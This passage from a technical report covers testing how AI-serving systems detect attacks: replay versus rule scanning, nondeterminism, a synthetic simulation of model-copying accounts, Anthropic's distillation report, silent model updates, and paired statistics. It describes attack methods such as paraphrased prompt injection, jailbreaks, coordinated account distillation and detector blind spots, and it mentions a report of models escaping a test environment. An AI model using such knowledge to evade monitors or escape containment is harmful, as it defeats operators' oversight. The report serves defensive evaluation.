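Operators who run their own models can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman became identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for the inference server SGLang. At temperatures above zero, the operator must also fix the seed, the number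 that determines the random draws in sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed does not remove the effect of batching.

These modes are useful for finding out why an attack worked, because the tester can repeat the run exactly. They are less useful for estimating how often an attack works, unless the live system also uses them. On a server with ordinary settings, an attacker can benefit from an unlikely output that the repeatable test never produces.

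### How often to repeat a replay

If a recorded attack succeeds 5% of the time, one failed replay is weak evidence that the defence works. The chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A tester would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a success.

The same arithmetic applies to checking a repair. If the company changes a filter and then replays the attack 20 times without success, there is a 36% chance that all 20 replays would have failed even with the old filter. The attack's true success rate could still be as high as 14%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

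Nightly replays need a similar allowance, because an alert that depends on the model's output may be missing even when the alert path works, if the model behaved differently that night. If the alert normally appears in 90% of runs, it will be missing by chance about one night in ten, but on three nights in a row only once in 1,000. An alert from a fixed rule that reads the request before the model runs should appear every time.

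Repeating the same attacks does not create new ones. Twenty attacks run ten times each make 200 runs, but the detector may respond to all ten runs of an attack in the same way. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of grouping with an effective sample size. If N is the number of runs, m the number of runs per attack and ρ the correlation between runs of the same attack, then:

Effective number of cases = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

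The table applies this to a detector that flags 180 of the 200 runs, a measured detection rate of 90%.

| Correlation between runs of the same attack | Effective number of cases | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 76% to 96% |
| 1 | 20 | 70% to 97% |

The correlation is likely to be high at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers about Feynman began with the same 102 tokens. If the first few words of an answer decide whether an attack succeeds, 1,000 repeats may therefore provide no more information than one. Fixing the seed at a higher temperature has a similar effect, because each run makes the same random draws. Testers who want independent repeats need a new seed each time.

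A company that can do only 200 runs will therefore usually learn more about its overall detection rate from 200 different attacks than from 20 attacks run ten times each. Repeats are better for measuring how reliably a particular attack works. Testers also need to say how they combined the results of repeated runs. If every attack succeeds in 5% of runs, the average success rate is 5%, but about 40% of the attacks will succeed at least once in ten runs. Either figure could be reported as the attack success rate.

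### Many wordings with the same effect

A model that always gave the same answer to the same request would still respond to many different requests in the same way. A sentence with ten words that each have five possible substitutes has about 60 million versions. Many will be clumsy or change the meaning, but a list of signatures can't include all the rest.

A replay test covers only the wordings in its recordings. If a vendor turns each recorded attack into a signature, the next replay may show perfect detection while the defence remains just as weak against paraphrases. Testers can check for this by writing several versions of each attack and withholding some from the people who maintain the detector.

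Testers should report results for each attack as well as the overall detection rate. Suppose they write ten versions of each of 20 attacks. One detector catches nine versions of every attack, and another catches all versions of 18 attacks and none of the other two. Both have a detection rate of 90%. The first misses one version of every attack, so a persistent attacker could carry out any of the 20 attacks. The second stops all the tested versions of 18 attacks, and its developers know which two to work on.

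### Hostile sessions that look ordinary

Some attacks, such as the questions an account sends to copy a model, contain nothing suspicious however they are worded. Lee's September 2026 simulation covers such accounts and other attacks on a fictional model provider. Lee knew of no public collection of real sessions labelled to show which were hostile. Providers have reasons not to release one, since it would reveal how many attacks had got through and help attackers learn what detectors look for.

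The data are therefore entirely synthetic. Lee's program first chose the type of each campaign at random. Of the campaigns, 30% copied the model, 20% used it for harmful purposes such as extortion, 15% were jailbreaks, and the rest included stolen credentials and attempts to overload the service. The program then chose who ran each campaign and how skilled they were. These choices influenced the number of accounts, the schedule, and how often accounts shared devices or internet addresses.

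In a copying campaign, accounts first sent harmless traffic like that of casual users, then tested the model, and then collected answers systematically. For each simulated day, the program applied the provider's restrictions, removed suspended accounts and assigned new subjects to the rest. It generated the sessions one at a time, so each account's earlier activity affected what it did next. The campaign ended when it had covered 80% of the chosen subjects or lost 70% of its accounts.

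The table compares a copying account during the main phase with a legitimate heavy user. Perplexity measures how unusual a piece of text is to a language model.

| Feature | Copying account | Heavy user | Lee's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 4 | 5 | Overlap |
| Requests per session | 33 | 25 | Overlap |
| Tokens per session | 1,800 | 3,000 | Overlap |
| Average perplexity of prompts | 0.0 | 0.2 | Overlap |
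| Average safety score | 0.03 | 0.04 | Overlap |
| Average time between requests | 3 seconds | 12 seconds | Partial overlap |
| Variation in time between requests | 8 seconds | 45 seconds | Key signal |
| Variation in perplexity | 0.15 | 0.8 | Separable |
| Variety of question structures | 0.25 | 0.43 | Separable |
| Sessions through the programming interface | 95% | 25% | Separable |
| New subject matter covered | 0.50 | 0.20 | Separable |

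Five of the 11 features overlap between the two accounts, and one overlaps partly. These include request volume and the safety score, which a simple rate limit or text filter would use. Most of the features that separate the accounts describe variation over a session, so a signature for a single request would not capture them.

Even a feature that Lee calls separable may be weak on its own. If there were 100 heavy-user sessions for every copying session, a rule that flagged all API use would flag about 25 legitimate sessions for each copying session it caught. The detector therefore has to combine several features.

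Replaying one recorded session would also leave out much of the evidence. Lee's detector uses each account's activity over the previous seven days and signs that accounts share devices or addresses. To test such a detector, the company would have to replay the whole campaign with its original accounts and dates. Otherwise the detector might miss the attack only because the test had removed the earlier activity.

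### The same detector scored against three sets of labels

Lee trained a detector made of many small decision trees and tested it on later sessions from accounts it had not seen. The test used three sets of labels. The true labels recorded which simulated accounts were hostile. The confirmed labels included only cases that investigators had established, often weeks later. The operational labels came from the provider's actions, such as suspending an account, and their errors included missed attacks, false accusations and attacks assigned to the wrong type. Lee trained the detector on the operational labels because a real provider would usually have these.

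The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that ranks sessions randomly gets a score about equal to the share of sessions labelled hostile.

| Labels used for scoring | Sessions labelled hostile | Area under the curve | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
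| True | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Confirmed | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80.1% | 36.0% |
| Operational | 1.47% | 0.313 | 37.9% | 36.0% |

Every row used the same detector and sessions. Lee concludes that the detector was more accurate than the operational labels used to judge it.

Missing labels can make a good detector look bad. Of 10,000 sessions in the test, about 322 were hostile, but investigators would have confirmed only about 70. A perfect detector that flagged all 322 would appear to have raised 252 false alerts, and its measured precision would be 22%. The operational labels also wrongly mark some harmless accounts as hostile. Lee applied each error to a whole account, so one mistake could affect many sessions.

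A real provider would see only the lower scores, and could not tell from a score of 0.313 whether it had a good detector with bad labels or a bad detector. Carefully reviewing a random sample of alerts would give a better estimate of precision. Recall is harder to check because missed attacks are rare. With the true labels and a 1% false-positive rate, only about one in 4,000 unflagged sessions in Lee's test was hostile, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would probably find none.

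The score of 0.993 is not evidence that the detector would work on real traffic, because Lee chose the behaviour of attackers and customers by hand and the detector learned differences that the program had created. The features it relied on most matched assumptions in the simulation, and Lee leaves open how circular this makes the result. The simulated hostile accounts also never switched from one type of attack to another, though real attackers sometimes do. Hostile sessions made up 3.22% of the test, and precision would be lower on a service where they were rarer. Lee describes the scores against true labels as "an optimistic ceiling".

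The score of 0.313 is no more general, since Lee also set the label errors and delays by hand. A provider with better records would see a smaller drop. But the cause of the drop also applies to real systems, where late, missing and wrong labels distort the measured performance of any detector.

Identifying the type of attack was harder than detecting that something was wrong. When Lee took the most probable label for each session, the detector almost never labelled a session as copying or jailbreaking, because harmless sessions were far more common. Lee then set a separate threshold for each type and required much stronger evidence before calling a session harmless. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.00 to 0.65 for copying and from 0.01 to 0.83 for jailbreaks. The scores for overloading the service and for stolen credentials fell, so the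 best thresholds depend on which attacks matter most to the operator.

### Anthropic's report on the copying of Claude

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that campaigns to copy a model are easier to recognise from many requests together than from single requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy abilities of its model Claude. The table gives its figures.

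| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any customer might send it. The sign of copying was that variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

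The accounts did not all behave alike. The three campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, but Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or at least about 3,400 each. A volume limit set to catch accounts like Moonshot's could miss a campaign that spread its requests across more accounts. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers.

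The campaigns also changed as they ran. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A signature based on the requested model would have gone out of date in a day, as would a replay set containing only requests to the old model.

However, other evidence varied less than the prompts. Anthropic says it linked accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and request metadata. It also says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Even a late alert can therefore be useful, although MiniMax had already collected many of the answers.

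This is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic does not report how many legitimate customers its detectors flagged or how many campaigns they missed. It also uses the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports, so it has a political as well as a commercial interest. Fortune (2026) treated the claims as allegations, and TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded by the time it published. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. This makes the general practice more believable but does not confirm Anthropic's numbers.

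### Models that change between tests

A replay result applies to the system the testers used, and customers may be using a different one a month later. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can change a hosted model's weights, safety policies and serving software without changing its endpoint. A company that rents a model may therefore see a different result even though it has changed nothing.

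In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes to the models at 189 endpoints run by ten providers. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" once an hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. These probabilities fluctuated even when nobody had changed the model, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next day's and reported only unusually large shifts.

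They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The endpoints had been observed for a combined 42.8 years, so the average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 7% chance of changing within a month of a test and a 35% chance within six months. The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none.

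The researchers could not verify the changes. Two of the providers they asked did not reply, and two others would not give details, though one said it made changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and a change in the probabilities does not prove that any attack became easier. But hourly checks of one endpoint cost only an estimated $0.14 a year. A company could use them to decide when to run a full replay test, provided the endpoint returns these probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them.

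Another study, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026), found much more variety behind model names. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent 69,600 identical requests to six OpenAI model names. Each reply contained a code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration that served the request. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, even the names that included a date, which users often take to mean a fixed version.

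The codes are weak evidence that a model's behaviour has changed, because OpenAI has not explained exactly what they represent and they may reflect differences in hardware or software. Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 codes for one dated version of GPT-4o, while Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in that version's output between June and December 2025. The studies covered different periods, but together they suggest that a provider can vary its servers widely without much visible effect on the model.

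Sometimes the behaviour clearly changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, so anyone relying on the first test would have misjudged how the model behaved.

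Version matching works for scanning ordinary software because, as Ristea and Mavroudis explain, each version stays the same. A hosted model's weights, filters and settings can change under the same name, so a match on the name does not show that an earlier finding still applies.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documents of nine model providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in use was the one described in its safety evaluations. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed does not keep behaviour constant, because the provider can still replace the model.

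A company can at least find out which of its own results have changed. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set. It defines drift as the probability that two successive versions produce different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t gives for request x, such as answering or refusing. D can reveal a change that the overall rate does not show. Suppose a defence blocks 450 of 500 recorded attacks both before and after an update, but the updated version misses 25 attacks that it used to block and blocks 25 that it used to miss. The detection rate is still 90%, but D is 10% because 50 of the 500 outcomes changed. The company can then examine the 25 new failures.

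Some of a model's answers would change even without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites research in which 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when the same version was asked again. The rates for newer models may differ, but a measured drift of 5% could be ordinary variation. Testers should therefore run the old version twice and compare the new version's drift with the disagreement between those two runs. Both runs need to happen before the update if the old version will be unavailable afterwards.

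### Where attacks do leave fixed traces

Much of what happens around the model in a model-serving system is ordinary computing, with exact names, addresses and commands. Variation in the model's behaviour therefore does not make every attack on the system hard to recognise.

| Part of the system | What often stays fixed | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Server software | A vulnerable version, or a program that the server should never start | Unpublished flaws are not on any list |
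| Accounts and keys | A key, address or payment method shared by unrelated accounts | The operator may see only its own part of the attack |
| Tool calls | The tool, destination, file or package in the call | Legitimate tasks may use the same ones |
| Prompts | Copied text and templates | Paraphrases |
| Answers | A secret that the operator knows in advance | Most harmful answers have no exact text |

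An attack on the server software often never reaches the model, so temperature and prompt wording do not affect its signature. A stolen key is the same string whatever prompts the thief writes. Even when a language model had written code in many forms, the connections between the code's parts provided stable signatures. A rule that measures response times, such as Splunk's prompt-injection rule, has no such stable signature to match because the times also depend on the server's load and the length of the answer.

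A model's variable behaviour becomes a definite action when it calls a tool. An attacker can word a prompt injection in countless ways, but if the goal is to make the company's assistant email a file to an outsider, the call to the email tool must contain an address. A rule can compare that address with a list of approved recipients without reading the prompt. Testers can send the forbidden call to a dummy email tool themselves and check whether the alert appears, without waiting for an attack on the model to succeed. This makes the test repeatable, and they can separately measure how often attacks cause the model to make such a call.

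The rule works only if the company can say which calls are forbidden. An assistant that writes to new customers every day can't be restricted to known addresses, and an attacker might use an approved address or tool. Summaries of tool use may also be unreliable for detecting misuse. In Lee's simulation, the detector was almost useless at picking out accounts that misused tools (area under the precision-recall curve of 0.006). Its inputs included the rate of tool use but not the commands or destinations, and Lee suggests that there were too few examples or that the features did not capture the behaviour.

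Attacks that consist only of text are the hardest to detect. A jailbreak from a paying customer's own account may involve no software flaw, stolen key or tool call. The operator then has to judge the meaning of the request and the answer, and both can vary each time.

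## Scanning and replay compared on the same system

A company can estimate what percentage of attacks its defences would detect by listing the attacks for which it has a detection rule, or by replaying the attacks and counting the alerts. The two percentages may be similar even when the methods give different results for many individual attacks. To find these differences, testers need to apply both methods to the same attacks on the same system and compare the results for each attack.

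### A paired test

The testers record two verdicts for each attack. The scanning verdict is yes if the company has a rule that matches the attack. The replay verdict is yes if the attack raises an alert before a deadline. The testers should define a match and set the deadline before they see any results. They should also keep the same rules, thresholds and software throughout, because a rule added between the scan and the replay would create a false disagreement.

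The table shows an invented example with 200 attacks.

| | Alert in time | No alert in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| No matching rule | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Scanning showed 60% coverage and replay showed a 55% detection rate, but the two methods gave different results for 50 attacks, a quarter of the total. Attacks with a matching rule raised an alert 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. A matching rule is therefore a useful but unreliable sign that an attack will raise an alert.

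The two percentages alone are not enough to work out how many attacks the methods disagreed on. With the same totals, that number could be as low as 10 or as high as 170.

The deadline can also change the result. Splunk's *Ollama Possible API Endpoint Scan Reconnaissance* describes a rule that searches only log entries at least ten minutes old, so the rule can't meet a ten-minute deadline. If 40 of the 90 attacks in the first cell depended on rules like this, a ten-minute deadline would reduce the replay result from 55% to 35%, but the scanning result would still be 60%.

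### McNemar's test

The American psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced a test for paired yes-or-no results in 1947. It ignores the 150 attacks on which the methods agree, because these add equally to both totals. If the two methods had the same true rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of attacks with a rule but no alert, and c the number with an alert but no rule. The test statistic is:

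(b − c)² / (b + c)

In the example, this is (30 − 20)² / 50 = 2.0. Chance alone produces a value of 3.84 or more in about 5% of tests, and 2.0 or more in about 16%, so the testers can't conclude that the true rates differ. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 12 percentage points. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, the testers should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly instead.

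The result does not mean that the methods agree. If they had disagreed on only ten attacks, all of which had a rule but raised no alert, the totals would still be 60% and 55%. But the statistic would be 10, which is strong evidence of a real difference. Testers should therefore report the number of disagreements as well as the statistic.

If the true rates differed by five points and a quarter of the verdicts disagreed, the company would need nearly 800 independent attacks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would probably learn more by investigating the 50 disagreements it already has.

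Some disagreements may be due to variation between runs. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), an automatic judge that graded answers by meaning changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature zero. Testers don't need a judge to see whether an alert appeared, but they may use one to decide whether an attack worked. At the rate in that paper, the judge would change its verdict on about 32 of the 200 attacks in a second run.

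*Beyond Leaderboards* reports a difference as an effect only if it exceeds the spread between repeated runs. This rule reduces false findings but can miss real differences. With five runs of each system, a difference must be about 5.8 times the standard deviation between runs to have an 80% chance of being detected. A simpler check is to replay every attack twice and count how many verdicts change.

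### Rules that raise no alert

The 30 attacks that have a rule but raised no alert are the most urgent, because the company believes it already detects them. The testers should first check whether another defence blocked each attack before it reached the part of the system that the rule monitors. If not, an engineer can follow the attack's records from the server to the analyst's screen and find where they stop.

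The server's log may never have arrived. Splunk's *Suspicious Ollama Activities* lists eight rules labelled with eight ATT&CK techniques, but all eight depend on the same server log. If that log stopped arriving, a coverage count would still include all eight techniques even though none of the rules would work.

Other logs arrive in a form the rule can't use. Some software merges similar entries, and Picus Security's *Identifying and Mitigating Common Issues in Detection Rule Effectiveness Through Validation* warns that merging can remove details. Keeping every entry prevents this but requires more storage and processing.

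A threshold may also be too high. Each match with one of Splunk's Ollama rules adds 20 points to a risk score. If the company alerted its analysts only at 100 points, a short attack that matched one rule once would not trigger an alert.

Finally, a rule may run too slowly on a busy system. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) describes more than 338 million attacks simulated on Picus customers' systems during the first half of 2026. Performance problems accounted for 49% of rule failures, up from 24% a year earlier, and log collection problems for 41%. A replay on an idle copy of the system might miss the performance problems.

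On average, the customers' systems logged 58% of the attacks but raised alerts for only 14%. They prevented 69%, so many of the attacks that raised no alert also failed. Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects logs and raises alerts. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* reports that an average of 13% of the rules in companies' SIEM software could never fire, because of faults such as missing log fields. At that rate, if each of the 120 attacks in the invented example relied on a separate rule, about 16 of those rules could never fire. Both sets of figures come from security vendors and cover company networks in general, so the rates for model-serving systems may differ.

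### Alerts without a matching rule

The other 20 disagreements are attacks that raised an alert although the scan found no matching rule. Behavioural rules are the most likely explanation. For example, Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* detects connections to an Ollama server from outside the company's network, regardless of the text sent. A scan for prompt-injection rules would not count this rule, but the rule could still raise an alert when an outsider sent a prompt injection.

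Such an alert gives the analyst less information. Elastic recommends checking whether the owner meant to expose the server, whether unexpected models have appeared and whether Ollama has started other programs. Elastic's rule can also fire if a company has misclassified part of its own network. Splunk warns that *Ollama Abnormal Network Connectivity* can raise false alerts when authorised users connect from other machines.

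The testers should check that each of the 20 alerts was about the attack. If five were coincidences, the replay result would fall to 52.5% and McNemar's statistic would rise from 2.0 to 5.0. That would reverse the test's result, and the testers would conclude that the true rates probably differ.

### The nearest published comparison

No published study appears to have run this full paired test on a model-serving system. The closest is Maiorano's *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), which describes a program that turns successful simulated attacks into detection rules. The program produced a rule for every attack that worked, and all 17 rules converted without errors for two log-search products, so a scan for matching rules would have reported 100% coverage.

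Maiorano then tested the three rules for prompt injection and jailbreaks on 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. The rules matched 30 of them in a simple text-matching program, but only 15 when Maiorano loaded the same prompts into OpenSearch, a program for storing and searching logs. McNemar's statistic is at least 5.0 regardless of which 15 prompts matched, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

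OpenSearch did not support the rules' word-boundary markers, so Maiorano removed them. Unlike the text-matching program, OpenSearch was also case-sensitive. Removing the markers should have made the rules match more text, so case sensitivity probably explains most of the lost matches.

The eight rules for web attacks fared worse, because removing the markers left them unable to match anything. They raised no alerts on 50 harmless web requests. Maiorano reports this as a fault, though it would look like a perfect result to anyone who didn't know the cause.

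Counting rules was also misleading because the three working rules matched the same prompts. They produced 45 matches on 15 prompts, so any one of them would have detected all 15.

The rules had a lower detection rate on HarmBench, another public collection, where they matched seven of 50 prompts (14%). HarmBench may be the fairer test, because Maiorano revised the rules after their first version matched none of the AdvBench prompts, adding terms such as "malware" and "identity theft" that occur in AdvBench. The revised rules also flagged two of 26 harmless prompts in OpenSearch (7.7%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 2% to 24%).

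The study is small, and its only author developed the program. It is also a log replay, because Maiorano put the prompts directly into OpenSearch instead of collecting them from a running server.

### A known server flaw

To find out whether a server has the vLLM flaw that let callers in without an API key, the company should trust a version check over a replay. A failed replay may only mean the tester built the attack badly.

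A list of rules is a poor guide to whether anyone would notice an attack. Splunk's rule *Ollama Possible RCE via Model Loading* responds only to error messages, so an attack that caused none would not trigger it. A scan could still count the rule as coverage for many attacks on an exposed Ollama server, because it has the ATT&CK label "Exploit Public-Facing Application".

To test the alert, the company should therefore rely on a replay against an isolated, vulnerable copy of the system. A few runs are usually enough, because the flaw does not depend on the model's output. The result remains useful until someone changes the server software, the logs or the rules.

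### A harmless-looking reconnaissance query

A company that has turned on Splunk's rules for Ollama has a rule for reconnaissance, but a replay of the requests from the busiest sender in GreyNoise's honeypot study would probably not trigger it. That sender averaged about 16 sessions every five minutes, and the rule's threshold is 120.

The company should trust the replay here if it keeps the original timing. If each session contained one request, a tester who ran the recording ten times faster would send about 160 requests every five minutes. That would trigger Splunk's excessive-requests rule, which the real sender would not have triggered. Log replay avoids a long wait because an engineer can run the rules over stored entries that keep their original times.

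The replay also needs harmless traffic that resembles reconnaissance. Splunk warns that dashboards, health checks and automated software tests often request the list of available models. Several employees sharing one internet address can also look like one very busy sender, so Splunk tells operators to adjust the threshold.

### A reworded prompt injection

A scan is least reliable for this attack. Splunk's *Ollama Suspicious Prompt Injection Jailbreak* detection measures only response times, but a scan could count it as coverage because its name fits the attack and it has two ATT&CK labels.

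A replay gives more trustworthy evidence of failure than of success. If a reworded injection works and no alert appears, the company has found a gap, whatever its list of rules contains. If an alert appears, the company knows only that its defences caught that wording in that run, so it still needs to test with withheld paraphrases and an adaptive attacker.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, guidance from a community project on software security, also advises testers to send forbidden tool calls directly to the access controls. Scanning and replay are both reliable for a rule about a fixed address or tool.

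### Costs and uses of the two methods

| | Scanning | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little computing, plus the work of keeping rules and version lists up to date | An isolated copy, harmless traffic, model runs and staff time to match alerts with attacks |
| Risk to production | Low if the scanner only reads | High on the live system, because the attacks are real |
| Repeatability | Same result from the same rules and data | Results may vary if they depend on the model or on timing |
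| New attacks | Missed until someone adds a signature | Untested until someone records or writes them |
| Change of model | Usually no change in the result | Detection rate may change, but only repeats can separate this from chance |

Maiorano estimates that an analyst takes 30 to 60 minutes to write a rule by hand, but only a few minutes to review one that a program has generated from a template. Writing the template takes two to four hours. These estimates come from internal observation, not a timed study. If they are roughly right, a company can raise its coverage figure much faster than it can test whether the new rules work.

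Replay tests can also fail for technical reasons. Maiorano's first attempt at five runs used up the model provider's daily allowance after the second, which made the other three invalid. Repeating the runs also exposed a faulty attack that the server had always rejected. Testers therefore need to separate technical errors from blocked attacks, or a broken test will make the defences look effective.

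The risk to production depends on isolation, which needs to be especially strong when an AI agent carries out the attack. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform. Help Net Security notes that operators of AIMap are solely responsible for complying with computer misuse and privacy laws.

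Changing the model can alter the coverage figure if the company writes rules only for attacks that work. In each of four runs against the same language model, eight of Maiorano's 17 attacks worked, and in a fifth run ten did. The number of rules would have changed although the system had not. Maiorano suggests creating a rule only if the attack works in a minimum number of runs. This would keep the list of rules stable, but an attack that works one time in five may still be worth detecting.

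### A schedule for combining them

| When | Scanning | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Every night | Versions, settings, open paths and missing log sources | One attack for each rule, to check the alert path |
| When a new flaw becomes public | Installed versions, immediately | The attack, on an isolated vulnerable copy |
| After a change to rules, logs or server software | Whether the rules still load and their log fields still exist | All recorded logs, then live attacks on the changed part |
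| After a change of model or filter, and monthly for hosted models | The new version or configuration code | The full set of attacks, with repeats and harmless traffic |
| Every three months and before a major release | The scanning half of the paired test | The replay half, with new attacks and an adaptive attacker |

The intervals are only a starting point. A company whose assistant can send money should test more often than one whose assistant only summarises public documents. OWASP AI Exchange advises testing regularly, at least before deployment, and reviewing the choice of attacks each time.

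The company can also use the paired results to decide what to repair first. The 30 attacks with a rule but no alert may share a few causes, so restoring one log could produce the missing alerts for many of them. The 60 attacks with neither a rule nor an alert need new defences, starting with the attacks that could do the most harm. For the 20 that raised an alert without a matching rule, the company should record which rule fired, so that nobody later removes it as unnecessary.

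### What a published result should state

Most official guidance on AI evaluation concerns what models can do. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide to choosing, running and reporting benchmarks. A response, *NIST benchmark reliability*, quotes the draft as focusing on capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to robustness. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government evaluation bodies, explicitly excludes tests of safeguards and of AI agents.

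OWASP AI Exchange comes closest to covering replay tests. It tells testers to send attacks through the system's normal interface so that they pass through the filters, and to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as in production. It also tells them to repeat each attack and report rates instead of a single pass or fail. If an attack works but raises an alert, it advises them to consider whether the response would be fast enough to limit the harm. It does not describe a paired comparison with scanning.

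A useful report of such a comparison would include at least the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model, server software, filters, rules and attack collection, with dates |
| Thresholds | The setting of each detector, the data used to choose it and the deadline for alerts |
| Harmless traffic | Source, amount, unit of counting and number of false alerts |
| Repeats | Runs per attack, temperature, seeds, spread of results and method of combining them |
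| Attempt budget | Attempts and accounts allowed, and what the attacker knew and saw |
| Paired results | All four counts and the result of McNemar's test |
| Gaps | Types of attack and parts of the system left untested |

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that tasks within the same benchmark can use different prompts, settings and scoring rules, and recommends a separate "evaluation pipeline card" for every scored task. In a paired test, the known server flaw and the reworded injection should each have a card, since one may need two runs and the other 50.

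The attacker's prompts may differ between tests for good reason, but the scoring should stay the same. NAAIMES recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every system in a comparison, and checking automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample. This check matters most when an attack's success depends on the meaning of an answer.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends repeating experiments, reporting the distribution of results and using a formal statistical test when comparing tools. NIST has also published a statistical method. According to NIST, it often measures the uncertainty of language model scores more precisely than current techniques. NIST demonstrated the method on 22 models and three benchmarks of general ability, so its value for attack tests is unproven.

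Publishing the attacks would let others repeat the test, but it would also let vendors tune their products to it. An independent evaluator could instead keep some attacks secret and publish only the results. PYMNTS reports that NIST's new evaluation programme uses blind test data for this reason, though it will start with models that process images and text, not the defences around them.
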